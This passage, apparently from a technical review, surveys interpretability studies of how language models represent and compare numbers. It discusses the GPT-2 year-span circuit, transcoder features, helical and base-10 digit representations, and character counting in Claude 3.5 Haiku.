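Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, intervened directly on number comparisons, with much less favourable results. He trained a ridge regression to predict the logarithm of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, then moved activations along the resulting direction. In the preregistered test, which used numbers written as digits, the two models reached 51.5% and 43.0%, short of the 75% required for success.

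Cacioli attributes the failure to the models' accuracy on these prompts, which was above 97% and left little room for an edit to change the answers. High accuracy can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets every pair of two-digit numbers right, and Hindupur and colleagues still changed its probability of naming the first number as greater by moving its activations. Cacioli's edits may have been too small, or along the wrong direction. His regression fitted a direction with 4,096 entries to only 26 numbers, so the fit was perfect at every layer and many other directions would have fitted equally well.

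He then tried harder prompts, such as asking whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. At layer 5 of the Llama model, the edit moved the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as random directions did. The change had the predicted sign and grew with the size of the edit. At layer 23, the edit had only 1.2 times the effect of random directions. The decline towards later layers agrees with what El-Shangiti and colleagues found, but a shift of 2.8 points is far too small to control the comparison.

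### The missing readout

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves a number for each name from a linear subspace, then uses these numbers to answer the question. Their edits support the retrieval step much better than any particular account of the comparison. They did not trace which attention heads bring the two years to the same place, or which neurons compare them there. A model that stored an answer for each pair of intervals on the line would also respond to these edits.

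Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, come closer to testing a threshold. They asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They hypothesized that the model represents the difference between the logarithms of the two numerals and a similar difference for the units, and chooses the first quantity if the sum of these differences is above zero. To test this, they used distributed alignment search on 20,000 examples to find subspaces for the two differences. They then replaced the numeral difference with its value from one prompt and the unit difference with its value from another, and checked on 1,000 new examples whether the model's answers matched the rule's predictions.

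Half of the replacements should have changed the answer and half should have left it alone, so neither answering at random nor changing the answer every time would score above 50%. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule based on differences scored higher than three alternatives at every layer reported. One alternative was that the model represents each complete quantity on a common scale. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, the first point where the model has all the information it needs for the comparison.

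Among the experiments that steer comparisons, this one best supports a threshold on a difference. It provides little evidence for or against a single direction, because each difference had its own subspace of 512 dimensions. The result persisted when Sasaki and colleagues varied the total from 256 to 2,048 dimensions, but even the smallest of these subspaces could contain a curve, a set of digits or many partial comparisons.

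They also tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one length over the other from the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. The sizes of these differences gave an *R*² of 0.71, but their signs alone gave 0.82. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the sizes gave 0.06 and the signs 0.76. The model's preference thus behaves more like a sum of two separate terms, one for which numeral is larger and one for which unit is larger, than like a smooth function of the differences. A threshold on the numeral difference would produce the numeral term, but so would many neurons that each handle part of the range, or a stored table of which numbers exceed which.

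## The view that comparison is a table spread over many neurons: GPT-2 and years

The idea of a stored table comes mainly from work on GPT-2 small and the year-span task. Hanna and colleagues traced GPT-2's answers back from the output to the start year, identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that produce them, and examined the neurons of one block. This showed where GPT-2 makes the comparison, but not whether it uses the size of the start year or memorised facts about which years come later.

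### GPT-2's answers

Hanna and colleagues drew the start years from a pool of 768 years between 1000 and 1899, all of which GPT-2 splits into two tokens. They excluded the earliest and latest two-token year of each century so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that GPT-2 could naturally write.

GPT-2's most likely continuation was always later than the start year, as were 98.6% of its top five continuations. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17" from the prompts, GPT-2 had to predict the century too. Valid continuations still received 94% of the probability on its 100 most likely tokens.

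GPT-2's scores varied considerably across prompts. The main score averaged 0.817, with a standard deviation of 0.193. Cutoff sharpness averaged 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.072, so the step at the start year is much steeper on some prompts than on others.

The probability falls 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars, dynasties and pilgrimages in GPT-2's training text tend to last about that long. The output therefore combines a comparison with an estimate of duration, and the mechanism has to give low probability to years well after the start year as well as to years before it.

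### From the output back to the start year

Ordinary patching is imprecise for tracing a computation through several layers. If a researcher replaces the output of MLP 10 (the MLP block in layer 10), MLP 11 also receives the replacement, so a change in the answer could come from either block. GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 11 is the last. Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which changes what a component sends along one route and leaves its other routes unchanged.

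To test MLP 10's direct effect on the output, they ran GPT-2 on the original prompt and on a copy whose start year ended in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". They then recomputed the answer to the original prompt, but took MLP 10's contribution to the final sum from the 01 run, while MLP 11 still received MLP 10's original output. A contribution based on 01 should make every year after 01 more likely, including many before the real start year, so the score falls if the component matters.

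Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output, testing all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on 490 prompts. MLPs 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9) had the largest direct effects. An MLP block at the final token has no direct access to the 32 in 1732, so they next searched for the components that send information to these blocks. The table lists the main ones, with the loss of performance when a block's contribution along each route came from the 01 run.

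| Block | Main suppliers | Loss through the direct route to the output | Loss through later MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8 and head 9.1 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 | Not reported | No such route |

The seven heads and four MLP blocks form a circuit, a small part of a model that is enough to perform a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists an eighth head, 6.1. The heads attend from the final token to the last two digits of the start year. MLP 8 affects the output mostly through later blocks, while MLP 10 affects it mostly directly.

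Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving it the original prompt and giving the rest of GPT-2 the 01 version. The model still scored 0.727, or 89% of its normal score, and its cutoff sharpness rose to 0.08. This is a hard test because the MLP blocks in the circuit also receive 01 input from all the components outside the circuit.

In the reverse arrangement, where only the circuit received 01, the score fell to −0.366. If nearly all the probability stayed on two-digit years, about two thirds of it was on years no later than the start year. This is roughly what we would expect if GPT-2 answered as though every war had begun in a year ending in 01, and so favoured end years in the first two decades of the century.

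Other circuits of similar size and location performed poorly unless they preserved some route from the input through the heads and MLP blocks to the output. Hanna and colleagues also extended the circuit back to the input tokens. At the position of the start year, three heads in layer 0 and MLPs 0 to 3 prepare the information that the later heads copy. With these parts also specified, the circuit scored 0.715.

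Attention to the start year depends on which year it is, and it is rather low for 01. An 01 run therefore differs from a normal run both in which year the heads copy and in how strongly they copy it, so some of the losses in the table may reflect weaker copying. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still uses 01 prompts to test methods for finding circuits.

The uneven attention also matters for the number-line hypothesis. Head 7.10's attention to the start year changes with the year, but not in proportion to it. Because attention weights scale what a head copies, the years could be spaced differently at the final token even if GPT-2 represented them on an evenly spaced line at their own position.

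### From a diagonal to a triangle

Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component and drew the results as grids, with one row for each start year and one column for each candidate end year. A cell is blue if the component raises that end year's logit and red if it lowers it.

For the heads in the circuit, the grid shows a blue diagonal. When the start year is 1732, these heads raise the token 32 more than any other token in GPT-2's vocabulary. They copy the identity of the start year to the final position, in a form that resembles a label for that year. Their direct contribution to the answer is unhelpful because 32 is a wrong answer, and the MLP blocks have to outweigh it.

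The grids for MLPs 9 and 10 have a blue upper triangle. For each start year, these MLPs raise the candidates after it and lower the rest, as greater-than requires. MLP 11 raises only about the first 50 years after the start year, which helps limit the duration. This band is much wider than the 15 to 20 years that GPT-2 favours, so something else must narrow it further.

MLP 8's grid has a diagonal but no triangle. This agrees with the patching results, in which MLP 8 affected the output mainly through the later blocks. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads identify the start year and that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 carry out the comparison together, in steps.

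Because the logit lens is inexact, they checked their analysis of individual neurons by repeating it with a different method, patching each neuron's direct route to the output and measuring the change in the real logits. The patterns were the same and differed only in size.

### The neurons of MLP 10

A triangle in the grid for a whole MLP block doesn't show what each neuron in the block contributes. Hanna and colleagues chose MLP 10, which has the largest reported direct effect, and patched its 3,072 neurons one at a time. Patching most of them barely changed the score.

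No single neuron produces the triangle, since each can only scale a fixed pattern. What the important neurons do instead varies widely:

- The fourth most important neuron raises late years whatever the start year.
- The tenth lowers all the candidates when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century, where few right answers remain.
- The third has no visible effect for start years from around 10 to 50, but a distinct pattern for all the others.

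Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons and got an imperfect triangle. When they added up the top 100 or 200, the logits consistently rose between the start year and the year after it, as expected from adding such tables together.

The individual neurons provide more information about the number line than their sum does. If each neuron in MLP 10 received only the start year's position on a line, its weighted input would always rise or always fall with the year, so the neuron would be almost inactive on one side of a threshold and active on the other. The tenth neuron fits this pattern, with a threshold near the end of the century.

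The third neuron is active for start years below about 10, inactive for the next 40 years, and active again after that. A single threshold on one line would not normally produce an inactive stretch in the middle. This exception may be small, because it concerns only the years 02 to 09, which GPT-2 represents somewhat differently from the rest. Still, the neuron's activity appears to depend on something about the start year besides its position in the order.

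The fourth neuron's activation can't be exactly the same for every start year, including 01, because replacing it with the 01 value would then change nothing and the neuron would not rank fourth. Either its activation varies a little and its pattern is strong enough for that to matter, or it behaves unusually at 01. Ranking the neurons with a second reference year, such as 50, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

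### An order among the start years

The circuit described so far could work even if the model didn't represent numbers in order. The heads could copy 97 unrelated labels, and the MLP blocks could store the right answers for each label. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked at how the activations for different start years are arranged.

They took 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98, and applied principal component analysis to the activations at the final token, without giving it the years. When they plotted the input to MLP 8 along the two leading directions, the start years lay in order, increasing clockwise. The inputs to the other MLP blocks in the circuit and the output of head 7.10 looked similar. The output of head 7.8, which is not part of the circuit, did not show this order.

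GPT-2's input vectors for the two-digit tokens, which it looks up before any layer runs, already follow this order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads may therefore only have to bring the two groups together and copy them to the final token.

This result made a magnitude direction in GPT-2 plausible, but the points lie on a curve in two dimensions. A straight direction can order them only if the curve never turns back along that direction. For example, points on a circle at angles of −60, 0 and 60 degrees have heights of −0.87, 0 and 0.87, so height puts them in order. If the arc continues to 120 degrees, the height rises to 1 at 90 degrees and then falls back to 0.87, the same as at 60 degrees. A single direction can order the points of a circular arc only if the arc covers no more than half the circle.

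Hanna and colleagues could not show that GPT-2 uses its ordered representation of numbers, because deleting the order from the activations did little harm to the model's answers. They had some reason to think the order matters, since they cite a toy model, trained on modular addition, whose number representations became ordered only when it began to generalise beyond its training examples.

### What a lookup table would mean

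In one sense, every MLP block is a table. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes each neuron as an entry whose key is its input weights and whose value is its output weights. The better the incoming vector matches the key, the more of the value the block adds. A block has this form whether it computes greater-than from a perfect number line or has memorised every answer.

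The two accounts differ in which start years a neuron's key matches. On the number-line account, it matches every year beyond some position. On the memorised account, it could match any collection of years, such as 17, 32 and 76, as long as all the neurons together give the right totals.

The neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied mostly respond to unbroken ranges of start years, which either a number line or memorisation could produce. The right answers for 32 and 33 differ in only one candidate, so a network that memorises answers would need fewer neurons if it treated neighbouring years alike. The order among the input vectors does not distinguish between the two explanations either, because years close together tend to appear in similar texts, and training could place their vectors side by side for that reason alone.

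They themselves place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. They see two arguments against a general mechanism for handling numbers. There is no causal evidence for the ordered representation, and GPT-2 fails at related operations such as less-than. Against simple memorisation, they point out that GPT-2 detects, imperfectly, when a text calls for a later number, finds the number to compare with, and activates the same circuit across several kinds of prompt. If the circuit only retrieves stored answers, it selects them in a fairly sophisticated way.

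Nobody found a stored list of answers in GPT-2, so the case for the table is mostly negative. The table is the explanation that remains if the visible order plays no part in the comparison. The table view also has to explain neurons like the tenth, which behaves much as the threshold account would predict.

### Replacing the neurons with learned features

The neurons may be hard to interpret partly because they are the wrong units to study. A neuron can take part in many unrelated computations, and a meaningful quantity can be spread over many neurons. To address this, researchers can train a transcoder, a wider substitute for an MLP block. It learns to produce the block's output from the block's input while keeping only a few of its units, called features, active at a time.

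Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, applied this method to MLP 10 on the year-span task and compared its features with the layer's neurons. Some of the features fire on ranges of years, as do several of the neurons Hanna and colleagues studied. At least one feature harms GPT-2's performance, so not every feature active on the task helps the model compare years correctly.

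It is also uncertain whether learned features are generally a better choice than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, a related method. They describe a circuit of about 100 neurons on a test of subject-verb agreement. They did not establish this for greater-than, but the number is of the same order of magnitude as the 100 or 200 neurons that give MLP 10 its sharp edge.

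*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) divides GPT-2's MLP blocks in a third way, using their weights. It splits the blocks' output matrices into 9,208 units and ranks them by their contribution to the greater-than task. A language model, GPT-5.5, then labelled the highest-ranked units based on ordinary Wikipedia passages that activate them. It labelled two of the top three units in layer 10 "numeric/year" (one responds to phrases like "published in 1758"), while the top units in layer 6 seemed to concern measurements, punctuation and assorted words. This supports Hanna and colleagues' view that number-specific processing happens in the later layers, though the labels don't show whether a unit responds to a year's position or its identity.

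### Goodfire's cross-layer replication

The most detailed study of features on this task is *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a 2025 post by the interpretability company Goodfire. It applies a method that Anthropic published in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025, and a survey that several laboratories published that August describes its results.

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the input of one MLP block and can contribute to the outputs of that block and every later one. Goodfire trained one on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 features per layer, 16 times the number of neurons, with an average of 79 active per token. Its token accuracy was 59%, so it is a rough copy of GPT-2's MLP computation. To analyze individual prompts, Goodfire added back the errors so that the MLP outputs matched the originals.

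Goodfire then built an attribution graph, a map of how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten likeliest next tokens, they took the 16 features with the largest contributions. Finally, they ran about 100 prompts with different start years and drew the same kind of grid that Hanna and colleagues had drawn for neurons. They picked out the clearest features by hand:

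| Effect on the candidate years | Start years for which the feature has this effect |
|---|---|
| Raises years after about 12, and those after 60 most strongly | Almost all |
| Raises years after about 15 and lowers earlier ones | Almost all |
| Raises years after 39, with some exceptions | Many, but none at all for certain years |
| Raises years from 10 to about 30 and lowers later ones | 06 to 14 |
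| Raises years around 11 | 11 only |
| Raises low years and lowers high ones | Below 27 |
| Raises even years and lowers odd ones | Odd years |
| Raises multiples of five and lowers their neighbours | Not specified |
| Raises years ending in 2 | Mostly years ending in 1 |

The features with broad thresholds have the same effect for every start year, so they don't compare years, though they can look like greater-than. The one in the top row would boost 62 relative to earlier years even if the war began in 1790. In their survey, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including Hanna, describe such features as a heuristic that does better than chance but is often wrong. Any dependence on the start year has to come from other features.

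The narrow features do depend on the start year. One acts only for starts from 06 to 14 and another only for 11. Goodfire writes that features like the second look more like special-case lookups than Hanna and colleagues' neurons do. If GPT-2 had many of these, each handling a small group of start years, together they would form the table that Hanna and colleagues suspected.

Goodfire found it odd that an influential feature promotes low years, since the task seems to require the opposite. The feature makes more sense given that GPT-2 tends to predict short durations. For a war that began in 1711, GPT-2 gives higher probability to end years up to about 1730, so a feature that makes low years more likely and high years less likely helps set the upper end of that range.

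The remaining features concern digits rather than size. Goodfire ranks the even-number feature sixth by contribution to the answer 20. In ordinary text, this feature responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example at the "and" of "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it encodes opposition in general. A feature's strongest examples are thin evidence for such a broad claim. The grids do show that information about the last digit affects GPT-2's choice of year. A position on a line would not easily explain this effect, since odd and even numbers alternate along it.

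### How far the transcoder's features can be trusted

The largest limitation of Goodfire's study is that every feature came from one prompt, with start year 11. The search could not have found a feature that acts only for start years in the 80s, and any narrow feature it did find had to be active at 11. The thresholds near 12 and 15 may also partly result from this choice. Goodfire expects that other prompts would reveal similar features for other ranges, and suggests that combining many prompts might remove some distracting features and leave a cleaner circuit. Hanna and colleagues averaged over all start years, which may explain part of the difference.

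A high contribution on one prompt is also weak evidence that a component matters for the task. Chen and colleagues show this for GPT-2 small on a different task, completing a sentence with the right name. They divided the credit for each answer among the model's components, and those in layer 0 received a lot of it on every prompt. On matched prompts without the task, credit for the components that mattered fell sharply, while layer 0 kept its share. Goodfire's multiples-of-five feature may resemble those layer 0 components, because round numbers are common in text whatever the start year, and contributions to the answer on a single prompt can't rule this out.

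Even with many prompts, a transcoder would tend to learn narrow features whether GPT-2 uses a number line or a table, because training rewards it for keeping few features active. Suppose GPT-2 did read the start year's position on a line, using 99 neurons with thresholds from 0 to 98. For a start year of 90, 90 of these neurons would be active at once, more than the 79 features that Goodfire's transcoder uses on average. Ten features that each cover a decade of start years would convey a coarser version of the same information with only one active at a time.

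Lindsey and colleagues also think this is probably why Goodfire's features are narrow. They report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model's activations, and give addition as an example. Other researchers have presented evidence that models add numbers represented on a helix, but attribution graphs for the same task show separate features for different combinations of inputs. Lookup-like features on the year-span task are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-2 uses a lookup table.

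The grid and a feature's responses in ordinary text also often disagreed. In the grid, the feature that raises years after 60 hardly depends on the start year. In ordinary text, it responds to the later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals, and so seems to depend on which dates came before. The feature that acts only for 11 in the grid responds in ordinary text before many numbers below 30. Goodfire could not explain these differences, but suggested that a grid may mislead because it shows one feature in isolation, and that the logit lens may not apply to features that write to several layers.

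Because a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, it can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a small artificial model with a known mechanism, the transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. The same could happen with GPT-2's circuit, since MLP 8 feeds MLP 9, and both feed MLPs 10 and 11. Goodfire's feature numbers imply that all nine features in the table read from layers 7 to 9, although MLP 10 has a larger direct effect on the answer than MLP 8 or 9. The transcoder may be using features in earlier layers to reproduce work that GPT-2 does later.

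## The view that numbers lie on curves or in separate digits

In GPT-2, the activations for different start years follow a curve, and some of the features that affect its answers respond to the year's last digit. Both patterns fit the view that models need more than one dimension to represent a number. Most of the evidence for this view concerns how models store or add numbers. The main exception is Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which traced a comparison between two quantities that both lie on curves.

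### A helix with several periods

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on every whole number from 0 to 360 and recorded the activations after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths, showed clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Part of the activation therefore repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does, and another part alternates between even and odd.

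GPT-J's activations also contain a nearly linear representation of numbers. For 0 to 99, the projection onto the direction of greatest variance rises roughly in proportion to the number. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, the projection jumped at 100, so the model seems to store three-digit numbers differently.

To capture both patterns, they describe a number *a* by a linear term and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. (They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.) This gives nine coordinates:

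*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

With a single circle, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

On the circle of period 5, the number 32 is 32/5 = 6.4 turns from the starting point. The six full turns lead back to the start, so only the remaining 0.4 of a turn, or 144 degrees, sets the position. The coordinates are cos 144° = −0.81 and sin 144° = 0.59. The table gives all nine coordinates for 32 and for two other numbers.

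| Part of the helix | 32 | 33 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 32 | 33 | 82 |
| Circle of period 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Circle of period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Circle of period 10 | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.31, 0.95) | (0.31, 0.95) |
| Circle of period 100 | (−0.43, 0.90) | (−0.48, 0.88) | (0.43, −0.90) |

A matrix with nine columns, fitted by regression, turns these coordinates into an activation. Each column is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching coordinate sets how far the activation lies along that direction.

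The three short circles put 32 and 33 far apart but give 32 and 82 the same position. The linear term and the longest circle put 32 close to 33 and far from 82. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are also larger, so the contrast is milder than it appears in the table. The column for the linear term is a magnitude direction, so the helix is compatible with numbers lying in order along some direction. The disagreement is about which of the nine coordinates a model reads when it compares two numbers.

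Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the one their formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They repeated this with other tasks and other formulas, including a nine-term polynomial, which describes a smooth curve with no repeating pattern. The table shows the largest rise at any layer for four of the six tasks.

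| Task | Real activation | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the circles to add and subtract, where the last digit has to be exact. None of the six tasks is a comparison. Division by 5 is probably the closest, since its answer depends on which range of five a number falls in, and the helix does no better than a smooth curve on that task. The short circles may therefore matter less for questions about size. A formula using the nine leading principal components also did better than the helix on division and on multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J's activations have some structure that the helix leaves out.

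Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model adds two numbers by turning the circles that represent one number by the angle of the other, like the hand of a clock. They found MLP blocks whose outputs fit a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles.

The same method could subtract, but on the circle of period 100 it would compare numbers correctly only when they are less than 50 apart. Each unit of the difference *a* − *b* becomes 3.6 degrees of angle, and a positive sine would mean that *a* is larger. For 90 − 20, the angle is 252 degrees and its sine is −0.95, which would wrongly make 20 the larger number. The rule is wrong for 780 of the 4,005 pairs of two-digit numbers and leaves another 40 undecided. A model that compared numbers on this circle would still need the linear term, or a circle with a longer period, for numbers 50 or more apart.

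### Digits in base 10

A circle of period 10 represents the last digit of a number. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) propose that models have such a circle for every digit, so that 375 is represented as a 3, a 7 and a 5 on three separate circles. They studied Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number up to 999, and Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into digits.

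Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit, a pair of directions whose projections should equal the cosine and sine of the digit's angle. The ten digits are 36 degrees apart, so 3 is at 108 degrees. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. A number counted as correct only if the probes got all its digits right. They repeated this for other bases, and for the whole value on one large circle.

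| What the probes had to recover | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in base 5 | 67% | 72% |
| Digits in base 9 | 7% | 8% |
| Digits in base 10 | 91% | 92% |
| Digits in base 11 | 8% | 12% |
| Whole value | under 1% | under 1% |

The failure of probes to recover whole values is weaker evidence about magnitude than it appears. A base-10 probe gives the right digit if its angle is off by less than 18 degrees, whereas a probe for one of 2,000 values has to be within 0.09 degrees. An activation could encode a number's size to within a few per cent, which is enough to compare most pairs, and the whole-value probe would still be wrong almost every time. The comparison with neighbouring bases is more convincing. Probes in bases 9 and 11 rarely succeed even though they have about the same margin for error as probes in base 10, so these models clearly do store decimal digits.

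Levy and Geva became interested in digits because of the mistakes that models make. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model represented a number as a position on a line, noise in that position would mostly produce answers close to the right one.

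They also tested comparison directly, which few studies of digit codes do. They asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Pairs tested | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,491 | 5.8% |
| Tens | 4,491 | 3.1% |
| Hundreds | 4,410 | 8.1% |

If the model compared noisy positions on a line, it should make the most mistakes on pairs that differ only in the units digit, because those numbers are at most 9 apart. Instead, it made more mistakes when the numbers were at least 100 apart. The magnitude-direction view doesn't easily explain this result, at least for this model and this wording of the question. But the result doesn't show that the model compares digit by digit, because some of the pairs at least 100 apart also differ in length, such as 21 and 121, and a model can compare correctly and then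 write down the wrong number. The test also can't be repeated on two-digit numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which makes no mistakes on them.

Comparing numbers digit by digit would take more steps than applying a threshold to one difference. The model would have to compare the hundreds first, then the tens only if the hundreds were equal, and then the units only if the tens were equal too. Even single digits are hard to compare when they lie on a circle, because no straight direction keeps all ten in order. Along the sine axis, for example, 1 and 4 have the same value. Levy and Geva did not look for neurons that carry out this digit-by-digit comparison.

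They did intervene on the digits in a simpler task. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes by repeating the number. At layer 3, they reversed the activation along the two directions for one digit, which moves that digit halfway round its circle. Doing this to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the expected number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to that number. Edits along a linear direction, meant to produce a specific number, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

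The digit circles therefore influence what the model writes, although the edit usually fails to produce the exact target. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways. The task itself favours a digit code over a magnitude, because repeating a number requires every digit, while a rough magnitude is enough to tell that 812 is larger than 375.

### Why text produces curves

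Models may store years on a curve simply because of how years appear in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue this for word embeddings, which are simple models that learn one vector per word using only how often words appear near each other.

Such a model in effect starts from a table with one row and one column per word. Each entry is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. The embeddings come from the table's eigenvectors, which are independent patterns that add up to the table. Larger patterns get more weight in the embeddings.

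Karkada and colleagues assume that for two years the entry depends only on the gap between them, so that 1800 and 1810 are as strongly associated as 1900 and 1910. In real text this is close to true, and the association fades roughly exponentially as the gap grows. When a table depends only on gaps, its eigenvectors are waves. Let *x* be the year, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Apart from a constant shift and a rescaling of each wave, the coordinates of a year are then

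*a*₁ sin(*k*₁*x*), *a*₂ cos(*k*₂*x*), *a*₃ sin(*k*₃*x*), …, with *a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²*k*ₙ²)).

Here σ measures how slowly the association fades. *k*ₙ increases with *n*, so the faster waves are smaller. Together the waves trace an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to these curves in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

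The formula implies that a search for a magnitude direction will misplace numbers near both ends of the range if it picks the direction of greatest variance. The slowest wave has *k*₁ = π − arctan(σ*k*₁), which is always more than π/2, so the wave always turns back before it reaches the ends. Suppose the years run from 1700 to 2000 and σ is 1, which means that the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 150 years. Then *k*₁ is about 2.03, and the wave rises only from about 1734 to 1966. Along this direction, the year 2000 has the same position as 1932.

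A linear probe can still recover the year by adding faster waves in the right proportions, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components. In the idealized case they analyse, nine components leave at most about 15% of the variance unexplained. A probe can therefore predict years well from a curve that spreads over many dimensions. This may help explain why Heinzerling and Inui needed several components to predict birth years, though they studied people's names rather than the years themselves.

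The curves are also robust to missing data. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their table, the months still formed a ring in the right order, because words like "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season.

These findings are all about how numbers are stored. A word embedding model never compares two years, yet its vectors for years lie on the same kind of curve. The curve alone is therefore not evidence that a language model uses it to compare numbers.

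### Line breaking as a comparison of curves

The strongest evidence that a model compares numbers using curves comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines at a fixed width, it must compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines. Neither number appears in the text, so the model has to count both.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions needed to capture 95% of their variance. They had first fitted a linear probe for the count, which reached an *R*² of 0.985, but that result could also have come from counts arranged along a straight line. Ten learned features together cover the curve, each active over a range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

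Two interventions show that the model uses this part of the activation. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues then took a text with lines of at most 50 characters and stopped it 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model normally breaks the line. When they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, in those six dimensions only, the model's decision changed accordingly.

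Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads make the comparison. The weight a head gives an earlier token depends on the dot product of two vectors. Here, one comes from the current token, which holds the character count, and the other from an earlier line break, which holds the width of the line before it. If each number were stored in a single dimension, the dot product would just be the product of the two numbers, which has no natural threshold.

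A simplified version with circles shows how two dimensions solve this. Put the count *i* at an angle of *ωi* on a circle and the width *w* at an angle of *ωw*. Let the head turn the count forward by the angle that corresponds to *d* characters. The sum of the products is then

cos(*ωw*) cos(*ω*(*i* + *d*)) + sin(*ωw*) sin(*ω*(*i* + *d*)) = cos(*ω*(*w* − *i* − *d*)).

The result depends only on the gap between the two numbers and is largest when *d* characters remain. With *d* = 5, the head responds most at 45 characters when the width is 50, and at 115 when the width is 120. The same rotation works for every width.

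A single circle gives a blunt response, which the extra dimensions help sharpen. The table compares a circle on which each character adds 2 degrees with the average of that circle and one on which each character adds 12 degrees.

| Characters away from the target gap | Slow circle only | Both circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
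| 30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The second circle makes the peak much sharper but adds a false peak 30 characters away. The ringing in Claude's character counts is a weaker effect of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues think it does little harm because the step that turns a head's scores into weights gives disproportionate weight to the highest score.

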